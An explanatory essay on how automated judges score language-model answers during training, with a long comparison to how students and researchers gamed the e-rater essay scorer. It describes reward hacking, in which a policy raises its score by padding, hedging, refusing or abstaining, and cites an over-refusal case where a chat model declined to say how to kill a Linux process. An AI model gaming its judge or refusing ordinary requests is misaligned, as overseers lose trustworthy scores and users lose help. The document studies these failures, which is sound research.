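# Automated reasoning judges that reward saying less

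## How automated judges train language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives a model knowledge and fluency but not the habit of answering questions. Developers teach it that habit afterwards, in post-training. Much of post-training involves having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judgments behind these scores used to come from people, but many now come from other models.

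A judge is a model that scores another model's output. The model that learns from the scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. Many judges check for errors, such as false statements or faulty steps in a calculation. A policy can raise its score with such a judge by making fewer errors, but it can also do so by giving a shorter answer, a vaguer one, or none, because these leave less to find fault with.

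The obvious reason to use models as judges is price. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert also offers the rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while model judgments have little noise but more bias. In training, noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not, and a policy that trains for long enough can learn to exploit it.

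### The training loop

The policy receives a question or request (the prompt) and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The judge scores each answer. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the word choices in the better-scoring answers slightly more probable and those in the worse-scoring answers slightly less probable. The process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

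In one experiment, *MatrixReward* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 2,560 prompts from a public collection. One model wrote three to five grading criteria for each prompt. On each pass through the prompts, Qwen3-8B wrote eight answers per prompt, and a larger Qwen model judged them. Three passes, with 480 updates in total, produced about 61,000 judged answers, and no person had to read any of them.

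Training usually updates the policy using only the judge's numerical score. If the judge also wrote an explanation of what was wrong with an answer, the standard update ignores it. The policy doesn't need to plan anything for its behavior to change. If the shorter answers in a group of eight happen to score better, the update makes shorter answers more likely, whatever the reason for the scores.

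### What judges read and return

Judges differ in what they take in and what they give back.

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The prompt and one complete answer | One number |
| Prompted LLM judge | Written instructions, the prompt, and one or two answers | A written verdict ending in a score or a choice |
| Critic | The prompt and one answer | A written account of the faults, which a further step may turn into a score |
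| Process reward model | The prompt and a solution cut into steps | A number for each step |
| Rubric judge | The prompt, one answer, and a list of weighted criteria | A mark on each criterion, combined into one score |

Developers make a reward model by replacing a language model's word-predicting output layer with one that outputs a single number, or score. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that answer A beats answer B to be σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it about an 88 percent chance. The rule doesn't record why an answer won, so if the people marking the pairs leaned toward long answers, scores will tend to rise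 with length.

A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose language model working from written instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set written for MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. Under these instructions, the judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but must not let length influence its verdict. Rewarding detail while ignoring length is difficult because more detailed answers are nearly always longer.

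Automated judges called critics describe an answer's faults in words. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model critiques an answer against written principles, such as truthfulness, and then revises it. The revised answers become training data. This method doesn't convert the critique into a score, though others do.

Process reward models come mostly from mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps. The labels are typically +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a wrong one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a step's score can mean either that the step is correct or that it makes a correct final answer more likely. A correct but unhelpful step gets full marks only under the first meaning.

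Rubric judges score an answer against a checklist. Lambert quotes instructions for writing science rubrics that give desirable items a weight from 1 to 5 and common pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2. Most of the points in such a rubric come from content, so an empty answer forfeits them. A rubric made up mainly of pitfalls would instead favor saying less.

The kinds of judge overlap. A rubric judge, for example, is often an LLM judge with a longer prompt. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts judges along several separate lines, including whether they return a number or a critique, score one answer or compare two, and look at the whole answer or at each step.

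Practice has also changed quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used fixed rules for checking answers, not neural reward models, in the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs that project from its technical report, quotes the report's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. According to DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it uses rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons in writing. The policy itself is the judge, and it trains at answering and judging together. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust. One worry is that the model may miss the same mistakes when judging as it does when writing.

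### Comparing an answer with its siblings

Many current training runs turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needed an additional network to estimate what score to expect on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question; *MatrixReward* drew eight. Each answer i receives an advantage,

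A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

GRPO scores each answer only relative to the other answers to the same question. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Subtracting half a point from every score gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, but the advantages stay the same. On a hard question where every full attempt contains several mistakes, a two-line reply with one mistake can score highest, and the policy moves toward it.

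*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that when all the answers in a group get the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, however many of them are wrong. If a policy has come to decline a certain question every time, all eight refusals score alike, every advantage is zero, and training on that question does not move the policy back toward answering. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a run that samples again whenever a group ties, but this can help only while the policy still answers some of the time.

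The training process can also change the length of answers independently of the judge. Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer, so each token of a short answer gets a larger update than each token of a long one. In a small example of Lambert's, with answers of four and seven tokens, the updates are 0.25 and 0.14 per token. As a result, short answers are reinforced more strongly than long ones when they score above average, and long answers are penalized less when they score below average. *DeepSeek-V4* describes another cause of shorter answers. If a computing cluster interrupts some answers midway and restarts them from scratch, short answers survive more often, and the policy drifts toward brevity. Answers that shrink during training therefore don't prove that the judge is faulty.

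### The penalty for drifting

Most recipes add a brake. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before the training run, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. In the textbook form that Lambert gives, training maximizes

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' probabilities differ. In practice, one estimates it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log(probability under the policy) − log(probability under the reference). The result is zero when the models agree exactly and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

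A rough calculation shows what the brake can and cannot do. Say the starting model replies "I don't know" to a given prompt one time in a hundred, and training drives it to reply that way every time. The divergence on that prompt is then the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the switch costs about 0.18. With β at 0.1, the value in the expert-rubric run, it costs 0.46. If the judge scores from 0 to 1, the switch pays whenever it raises the average score by more than that. (GRPO sets the penalty against standardized scores and averages it over tokens, so its exact exchange rate differs.)

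Some developers don't penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model. *DeepTool* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, and *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes the penalty term so that the policy can explore more freely. The reference model can also change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy becomes the new reference model at the start of each round, so small drifts can add up over several rounds.

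### When the score and the task part ways

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task the score is meant to measure. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, because a policy that hacks its reward scores higher on new prompts too.

Lambert recounts an early measurement by Anthropic researchers, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used the first model's scores for training and the second's only for monitoring. At first, both sets of scores rose. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Such a comparison needs a judge that was not used in training. *MatrixReward* graded its finished models on four public benchmarks with the same Qwen model that had judged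 the training answers, so a quirk of that judge could count as progress in both training and evaluation.

Reward hacking can teach a policy to say more or to say less, depending on which its judge rewards. Liu and colleagues cite work in which chat models gained reward by inflating their answers. They also cite mathematics runs in which policies either padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps or cut them to extremely few steps, and neither change produced more right answers. Lambert's list of warning signs from early chat models includes hedging and excessive refusals, and the same chapter also mentions verbose, confident answers that were no more helpful.

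### Three ways of saying less

Take the question "Why were the Hubble Space Telescope's first pictures blurred, and how did NASA fix them?" A policy could answer it in these ways:

- **Fully:** "The maker ground the main mirror slightly too flat at the edge, by about two thousandths of a millimeter, so the light did not come to a single focus. In December 1993 shuttle astronauts installed small corrective mirrors and a new camera with its own built-in correction."
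- **Briefly:** "The main mirror had the wrong shape, and astronauts installed parts to correct for it."
- **With hedges:** "There may have been some issue with the optics, which later work possibly helped to address."
- **Not at all:** "I don't know."

The brief answer makes fewer claims. The hedged one makes claims so weak that a judge looking for false statements could hardly mark any of them false. The last makes none, which is usually called abstention. Factual precision and coverage distinguish these cases. Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are correct, and coverage is how much of the wanted and available information the answer contains. If the full answer had wrongly dated the repair to 1994, its precision would have fallen below that of the brief answer, although most readers would still learn more from it.

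Saying less is a fault when the policy withholds correct information that it has and the user wants. If a model reliably produces the story of the mirror when asked, "I don't know" is a failure. But it is better to leave out a claim that would probably have been wrong, such as a year that the model gives differently each time. Brevity is also fine when the user asked for it.

To test whether a model has a piece of information, researchers can ask it the same question many times, both before and after the training run, and count the correct answers. For many questions, the model is right only some of the time, perhaps six times in ten. In those cases, an honest hedge serves the user better than silence or false confidence. For example, "Probably 1993, but check" gives the user the information and indicates how reliable it is. Hedging becomes a fault when it makes the model sound less reliable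 than it is.

Lambert reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a user asked a chat model how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). The model declined, saying that harming processes or other living beings is unethical. This case is easy to judge because the answer is simple and the user plainly wanted it. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone for such refusals, because the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also shape them.

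Penalizing errors should remove claims that would probably have been wrong. Whether it also removes correct claims is an open question. The answer depends partly on what the judge can check and partly on how many points a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer each receive.

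## How automated essay scorers were gamed

Computers were scoring student essays decades before language models were used to judge one another's output. In 1966 the education researcher Ellis Page reported that a program's scores could pass for a human reader's. The best-documented program since then is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Both ETS and its critics have published ways that test takers can raise their e-rater scores.

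### From essay to score

E-rater measures features that tend to go along with good writing, rather than following an essay's argument. For example, it uses the share of uncommon words as a stand-in for apt word choice. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes ten such features.

| Features | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors of each type, relative to the number of words |
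| Organization | How far the essay falls short of a standard plan: an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion |
| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary level and word length (two features) | How rare the words are, and how many letters they have |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | How closely the essay's words match those of earlier essays on the same question, at each score level |

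The program measures how far each feature of an essay is from the average essay, takes a weighted average of these distances, and rescales the result so that its mean and spread match those of a human reader's scores. The weights usually come from regression, which finds the combination of features that best predicts human readers' scores. Attali and Burstein fitted weights on more than 25,000 essays by schoolchildren, business school applicants and TOEFL takers. Organization and development received the largest weights. The two topic features, the only ones that depend on the question, together received 15 percent of the weight on average.

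ETS later dropped the topic features, which measured what an essay was about, from its GRE scoring. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, gives the comparison behind that choice. On essays arguing a position, scores from the version without topic features correlated at 0.79 with a human reader's scores, higher than the 0.74 correlation between two human readers.

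Attali and Burstein themselves warn against reading much into such figures. They note that a program that only counted words would agree with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other, and "clearly, such a system is not valid." Good writers tend to write more under time pressure, so length predicts quality as long as people don't write long essays just to raise their scores.

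### Counting errors

To find errors, e-rater looks for pairs of neighboring words, or parts of speech, that turn up much less often in edited text than chance would suggest. It then has to allow for length, because a long essay offers more chances to go wrong. Attali and Burstein divide the number of errors by the number of words, but first they add one to the count:

error measure = log((errors + 1) / words).

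The added one and the logarithm are there for statistical reasons. Many essays contain no errors of a given type, and without the adjustment the values would bunch up at zero. But the adjustment also changes which essays come out ahead, as three invented essays show. (The last column leaves out the logarithm, which doesn't affect the order.)

| Essay | Errors | Errors per 100 words | (Errors + 1) per 100 words |
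|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, no errors | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 words, one error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 words, three errors | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |

A scorer that took off a point per error would rank the long essay last, but e-rater's measure ties it with the flawless short one. The effect grows as essays get shorter. A perfect ten-word reply gets a value of 10, the same as a 400-word essay with 39 errors. Attali and Burstein mention that a short error-free essay gets a worse value than a long one, though they don't present this as a safeguard against rewarding short essays.

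### Invited attempts to fool e-rater

Around 2000, ETS researchers invited people to trick the program in a study called *Stumping e-rater*, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarize. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. The researchers asked each participant for essays that e-rater would score higher than they deserved and essays it would score lower. To determine the deserved scores, two trained readers graded the essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6 without knowing what each writer was attempting.

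The writers produced 63 essays. They meant 30 of them to score too high, and 26 did. Twenty of those 26 scored at least one point above the human score, and three scored at least three points above it. Of the 24 essays meant to score too low, only ten did, and none by more than two points.

Writers fooled automated essay scorers by making their essays longer or more elaborate. Repetition worked best. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times, while others repeated one paragraph after rewording its opening, changing a few other words and reordering its sentences. Writers also got higher scores than they deserved for essays that rambled or missed the point but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

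E-rater came within a point of the human readers on about 65 percent of these essays. In a separate ETS study, it did so on 93 percent of essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were writing as well as they could. The program's accuracy depended on writers not trying to exploit it. ETS later added filters that detect heavy repetition and off-topic essays.

### Nonsense that earned top marks

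Defenders of automated scoring responded to such results by arguing that experts could fool the programs but students could not. To test whether fooling them required expertise, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates wrote a program in 2014 that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. One essay includes the sentence "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the program, named the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, took only four weekly meetings to write and was based largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published.

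BABEL's essays got high scores from all four scoring programs the team could access. For e-rater, the team used a practice website that scores sample GRE essays. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the length and score of all 38 scored essays. The scores are grouped by essay length below.

| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 words | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 words | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
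| 955–998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All of the essays are gibberish, so differences in quality can hardly explain the pattern. Perelman made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Length also stopped helping once an essay exceeded the site's limit. An essay of 1,071 words got a warning that it was too long to score.

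Attali and Burstein say they took care to keep their features fairly independent of length, and their organization feature gives no credit for main points beyond the third. But length can still help. If a text contains no errors the program can detect, doubling its length halves the error measure before the logarithm is taken. An ETS study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection found that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays, which supports Perelman on this point.

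Rare words alone had less effect on scores. Other ETS researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. BABEL manipulated vocabulary, sentence structure, linking phrases and length at once.

### The detector and the reply

ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 test questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none set off its existing warnings. The 2016 version lowered many of the scores, but they were still, in the researchers' words, "much higher than deserved."

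The researchers also offer a possible explanation for the high scores. BABEL's words were so rare that its values on the vocabulary feature didn't overlap with those of real students. E-rater's formula adds up weighted feature values without checking whether any student has ever produced such values. In ordinary essays, somewhat rarer words go with somewhat better writing. If this explanation is right, a weight fitted to those essays kept adding points for rarer words far outside the range in which anyone had tested it.

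The same unusual values made BABEL essays easy to spot. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's features to tell BABEL essays from student essays. It sorted all 41,260 essays in its test set correctly, 21,851 from BABEL and 19,409 from students. It then flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real tests, according to the paper's table. (The abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five writing tasks.) Human readers had given 89 of those 90 essays a score of 1 or less, so the detector did almost no harm to honest test takers.

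In his 2020 reply, Perelman calls the detector a solution in search of a problem. No student can run BABEL in an exam room, and he built it to expose the scorer's weaknesses, not to help anyone cheat. But students can memorize long words and pad their sentences, and he expects the detector to miss essays written that way. Cahill and colleagues had already conceded that students were unlikely to produce text as incoherent as BABEL's, and that an essay mixing nonsense with sensible writing might be harder to catch. Their detector's perfect test result is therefore weak evidence that it would catch padded student essays, which are the kind that matter in an exam.

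A more general approach measured how closely the words in an essay relate in meaning. On four of the five tasks, the most coherent BABEL essays scored only about as high as the least coherent student essays. On the fifth, where students summarize and compare two sources, the scores overlapped considerably, so a cutoff strict enough to catch the BABEL essays would also have flagged student essays.

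### Memorized sentences

Memorized text may also inflate scores. For years e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. It showed no such gap for Taiwan, where people speak the same language. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggest that coaching schools may be responsible, because they have students memorize long stretches of text. A human reader who recognizes the text marks it down as partly off topic, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and organization. Perelman suggests that e-rater's difficulty detecting wrong or missing articles ("a" and "the") may also contribute to the gap. In one study he cites, the classroom version caught only about 40 percent of these errors.

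Reusable prose of this kind is usually called shell text. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) examined it in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, their study of score gaps between groups of test takers. According to a passage quoted in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, the study's raters found shell text and wording copied from the question throughout the essays from China.

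*A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the same TOEFL Resources blog, recommends placing a bland, pre-written sentence in each body paragraph, so that 15 or 20 percent of the essay is in perfect English before students write anything of their own. It warns that using more pre-written text than this raises the risk of an off-topic flag. These are a teacher's estimates, and the post doesn't test whether scores go up.

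Of all the methods aimed at e-rater, adding sentences that assert nothing about the question comes closest to saying less. The essay gets longer but its content stays the same, and the added correct words dilute the student's mistakes, so the error measure improves. A language model that fills its answers with safe general remarks would similarly improve its score from a judge that measures the share of false statements.

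ETS counters gaming by changing the questions as well as the scoring. Wendler and Bridgeman describe essay questions with several variants, each asking about a particular aspect of the topic, so that a memorized response no longer fits. This relies on a reader noticing whether the essay answered the specific question. E-rater could score the variants, but its GRE version leaves out topic vocabulary, so the off-topic filters and human readers must catch responses that don't fit.

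### Did short essays ever profit?

Almost all of these exploits worked by writing more. The experiments include no report of a writer earning a high score from e-rater with a short, simple and safe essay, and the limited evidence suggests that short essays scored poorly. BABEL's four shortest essays received its four lowest scores. Perelman also reports that when Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, it got only 2s and 3s.

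E-rater's design explains much of this. An essay that stops after one point loses credit for organization, and thin paragraphs lose credit for development. The 1 added in the error measure counts against short texts, and a separate warning flags essays that are too short to score. Errors make up only part of the total score, and most of the rest rewards material the writer has to supply. ETS didn't build a scorer that only subtracted points for mistakes, which might have produced a different result.

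### Writers who avoid what they find difficult

Research on language learning offers better evidence that a low error count can hide missing content. In 1974 the linguist Jacquelyn Schachter studied how speakers of Persian, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese used relative clauses in English, such as "who called yesterday" in "the man who called yesterday." Chinese and Japanese place such clauses before the noun, which suggested that their speakers would have more trouble with the English form. *Error Analysis and Transformational Linguistics* (Ney, 1982) reports that the Chinese and Japanese students made fewer errors than the others, but had largely avoided writing relative clauses.

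A teacher who looked only at mistakes would have concluded that these students had mastered the construction. Ney quotes a later paper by Schachter and Marianne Celce-Murcia, who criticize researchers for extracting the errors from student texts and then putting the texts aside. They compare this to "describing a code of manners on the basis of the observed breaches." Such a record omits the correct sentences and the sentences a writer never attempts.

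Later researchers made avoidance easier to measure by fixing in advance what the learner should produce. Kunter and a co-author analyzed 3,840 relative clauses from Persian speakers at three levels of English, using a translation test with six types of clause. Each sentence called for a particular type, so it was easy to see when a learner substituted another. The learners mostly avoided the harder types. Persian speakers were among those who had made more errors in Schachter's study, so the same group can both make errors with a difficult construction and avoid it. *Errors, avoidance, and L1 transfer in English relative clauses* (Bahar, Kunter and Kos, 2026) studied speakers of Sorani Kurdish with a translation test, a sentence-combining test and argumentative essays. Avoidance is harder to recognize in the essays than in the tests because the writers choose which constructions to use.

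These studies don't show that penalties cause avoidance. Learners may avoid a construction simply because they find it difficult, even when nobody is marking their work. To isolate the effect of a penalty, a researcher would have to assign some learners to a marking scheme that deducts points for errors and others to one that doesn't, then count how often each group attempts the difficult forms. Schachter's result does show that learners can make fewer errors because they attempt a form less often, so anyone interpreting a low error count must also count the attempts.

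Ney also quotes the composition scholar David Bartholomae, who says of a student with weak verb endings that fifteen weeks of drill might raise his test scores but would not change how he writes. This is a teacher's judgment rather than a measurement, but researchers now have the same worry about reward hacking.

### What carries over to model judges

Writers who try to raise an automated score do more of what the scorer counts and neglect what it doesn't measure. With e-rater, this led to longer essays, rarer words and memorized sentences. These changes reflected the particular features e-rater measured, so they aren't evidence that automated judges in general reward saying more. Reward models later showed a similar preference for length, which they learned from human preferences. A critic that takes off a point for each fault it lists works like the first column of the error table above,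 where the short essay beats the long one and a blank page would score as well as a flawless essay.

Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment by Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman on three open-source programs that score short answers. Higgins and Heilman made answers longer, repeated words from the question, or added general academic vocabulary. The effect on scores differed greatly between programs, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that one can't estimate how susceptible a program is to gaming from its design and settings alone. The same caution applies to a language model with carefully written grading instructions.

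Agreement with people on ordinary writing is weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate when a model is trained against it. E-rater agreed with human readers far less when writers tried to fool it, and BABEL's essays scored well with vocabulary unlike any in the essays used to set the weights. Training a policy against a reward model creates a similar situation, because the policy gradually shifts toward answers that differ from those people compared to produce the reward model's training data.

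BABEL's gibberish fooled e-rater because e-rater didn't measure whether sentences made sense. Language models are much more sensitive to meaning, so the same gibberish is probably a poor way to fool a modern judge. Padding and stock phrases are more likely to work, since they make sense and can be true.

A policy in training can also learn to game its scorer without a description of it, because it receives scores on thousands of its own answers. By contrast, when these studies appeared, a GRE candidate wrote two essays and got little feedback on what earned the points. The writers who beat e-rater had read a description of it beforehand, and Perelman's team worked from ETS's publications.

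Finally, the GRE used human readers alongside e-rater. Wendler and Bridgeman report that in 2014 e-rater only checked a human reader's score. If the two scores disagreed, a second person read the essay, and e-rater's score never counted toward the final score. By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and machine scores when they agreed closely, but a person still read every essay. When a filter flagged an essay as repetitive, off topic or too short, e-rater could decline to score it and leave it to a human reader. An automated training loop usually has no such reader, so its designers must decide in advance how many points an empty or evasive answer receives.

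## When a penalty for errors makes silence the best-scoring answer

Suppose a user asks for some facts about a member of a town council. A model can make five claims: her party, the ward she represents, the year she was first elected, her university and her month of birth. Its confidence in them is 0.98, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, respectively. For now, assume that these numbers are accurate (claims with confidence 0.8 are right eight times in ten), that the claims are right or wrong independently of each other, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The best-scoring answer then depends only on how the judge scores right and wrong claims.

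Under every rule below, a model should choose its most certain claims first, so it only has to decide how many to make. The table gives the expected scores, with the best in each column in bold.

| Claims made | Precision | Chance that all are correct | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 4 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.98** | **0.98** | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.76 | **1.40** | 0.54 |
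| 3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.36 | **1.40** | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.42 | **2.56** | 0.40 | **0.73** |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 2.16 | −2.10 | 0.72 |

### Averages and all-or-nothing scoring

Factual precision averages over the claims in the answer. The first claim alone scores 0.98, but all five together average 0.716 because each claim is less certain than the ones before it. The highest-scoring answer therefore gives only the councillor's party. This answer gives the user much less, with an average of 0.98 correct facts compared with 3.58 in the full answer.

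Precision can also reward padding. If the model adds five remarks that are certainly true, such as "the town has a council", the expected precision of the full answer rises from 0.716 to 0.858. Test takers did the same when they added memorized sentences to lower their error rate.

All-or-nothing scoring gives a point only if the whole answer is free of errors. The chance of a point is the product of the confidences, so it falls from 0.98 for one claim to about 0.13 for five. Long answers often fail even when the model is very reliable. An answer with 100 independent claims, each 99 percent certain, has only a 37 percent chance of containing no error.

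Neither formula defines a score for a blank answer. Its precision is zero divided by zero, so whoever writes the scoring code has to pick a value. If that value is 1, or if the judge only checks whether the answer contains an error, a blank answer gets a perfect score, higher than the 0.98 for naming the party. If the value is 0, the one-claim answer scores higher.

### A point for each correct claim, a penalty for each wrong one

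Net scoring adds up the claims instead of averaging them. A correct claim earns one point and a wrong one costs k points, so a claim with confidence p is worth

p − k(1 − p)

on average. This is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the model should make the first four claims. With k = 4 the threshold is 0.8. The first two claims are then worth 0.9 and 0.5 points, the third is worth exactly nothing, and the other two lose points, so the model can stop after two or three.

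Each claim is scored separately, so a doubtful fifth claim does not reduce what the first one earns. In this example, silence scores best only when k is above 49, because then even the 0.98 claim falls below the threshold. The limiting case is a critic that only subtracts points for faults. The five claims then lose 0.02, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 points on average, so a blank page scores best.

### Adding a term for coverage

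To keep one-claim answers from winning, evaluators often combine precision with a measure of coverage. A common choice, F1@K, comes from SAFE, a Google DeepMind method that splits an answer into single claims and looks each one up. In the form that *VERISCORE* (2024) uses, an answer with n claims, S of them supported by evidence, gets

P = S/n, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

and an answer with no supported claims gets zero. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains it as the number of supported facts up to which a user cares about coverage.

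If the answer has at most K claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the model's confidence in it is more than half the current expected score. With K = 5, the expected score after four claims is 0.73, so a fifth would need a confidence above 0.36. The month of birth, at 0.3, would lower the score. The best answer has one claim when K = 1 and three when K = 3. When K is 7 or more, the best answer states all five claims, even though the month of birth is 70 percent likely to be wrong.

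A coverage term can overcorrect and encourage doubtful claims. Because F1@K never exceeds 1, until an answer has K claims, a new claim never needs more than a 50% chance of being correct to raise the expected score. That threshold may suit a trivia question, but it is low for medical advice.

*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims per response across all the models it compares, which makes sense for ranking finished models. If a training run instead recomputed K from the policy's own answers, K would fall as the answers got shorter, and short answers would keep getting full marks.

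F1@K also counts every supported claim, relevant or not. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead extracts a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the answer covers. Irrelevant padding doesn't raise that score, but the method requires a good list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses F1@K to evaluate long answers, describes a complete list as infeasible for open-ended questions.

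### Negative marking in exams

The threshold k/(1 + k) also applies to whole questions. Some exams take off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The threshold is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, which is the success rate of a blind guess. A student who can rule out one option has at least a one in four chance of being right and should answer.

Students don't all follow this rule. In an experiment with practice questions from SAT II history tests, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* found that everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play it safe girls*, studied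 about 10,000 mathematics tests and found that women also left more blanks than men on the half of the questions that gave credit for an omitted answer.

The pattern varies between exams. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track of Turkey's college admissions test, but found no significant difference in the other tracks. On literature questions, men in the quantitative track skipped more than women. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports a field experiment with more than 500 economics students in Spain, in which randomly assigned penalties did not harm women's results.

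*Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* pooled 15 exams chosen for their large gender differences. Women abstained 3 percent more than men and gave 3 percent fewer correct answers, while the share of wrong answers did not differ significantly. On these figures, women's extra caution removed correct answers and hardly any errors. Because of how the exams were chosen, the size of the effect isn't typical, but the result is a clear case of a penalty suppressing knowledge.

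Elimination testing lets students show partial knowledge by marking the options they know to be wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this method with negative marking and found that the share of students who left any question blank was, on average, 28.3 percent lower under elimination testing. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is an honest hedge, which net scoring cannot credit if the judge only marks answers right, wrong or missing.

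### Most tests of language models reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests of language models usually have the opposite problem and reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know." The penalty k and the threshold are then both zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these benchmarks, so the scoring favors models that guess when they are unsure.

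Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in *Nature*, explains that under the judge's instructions an admission of ignorance could get 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

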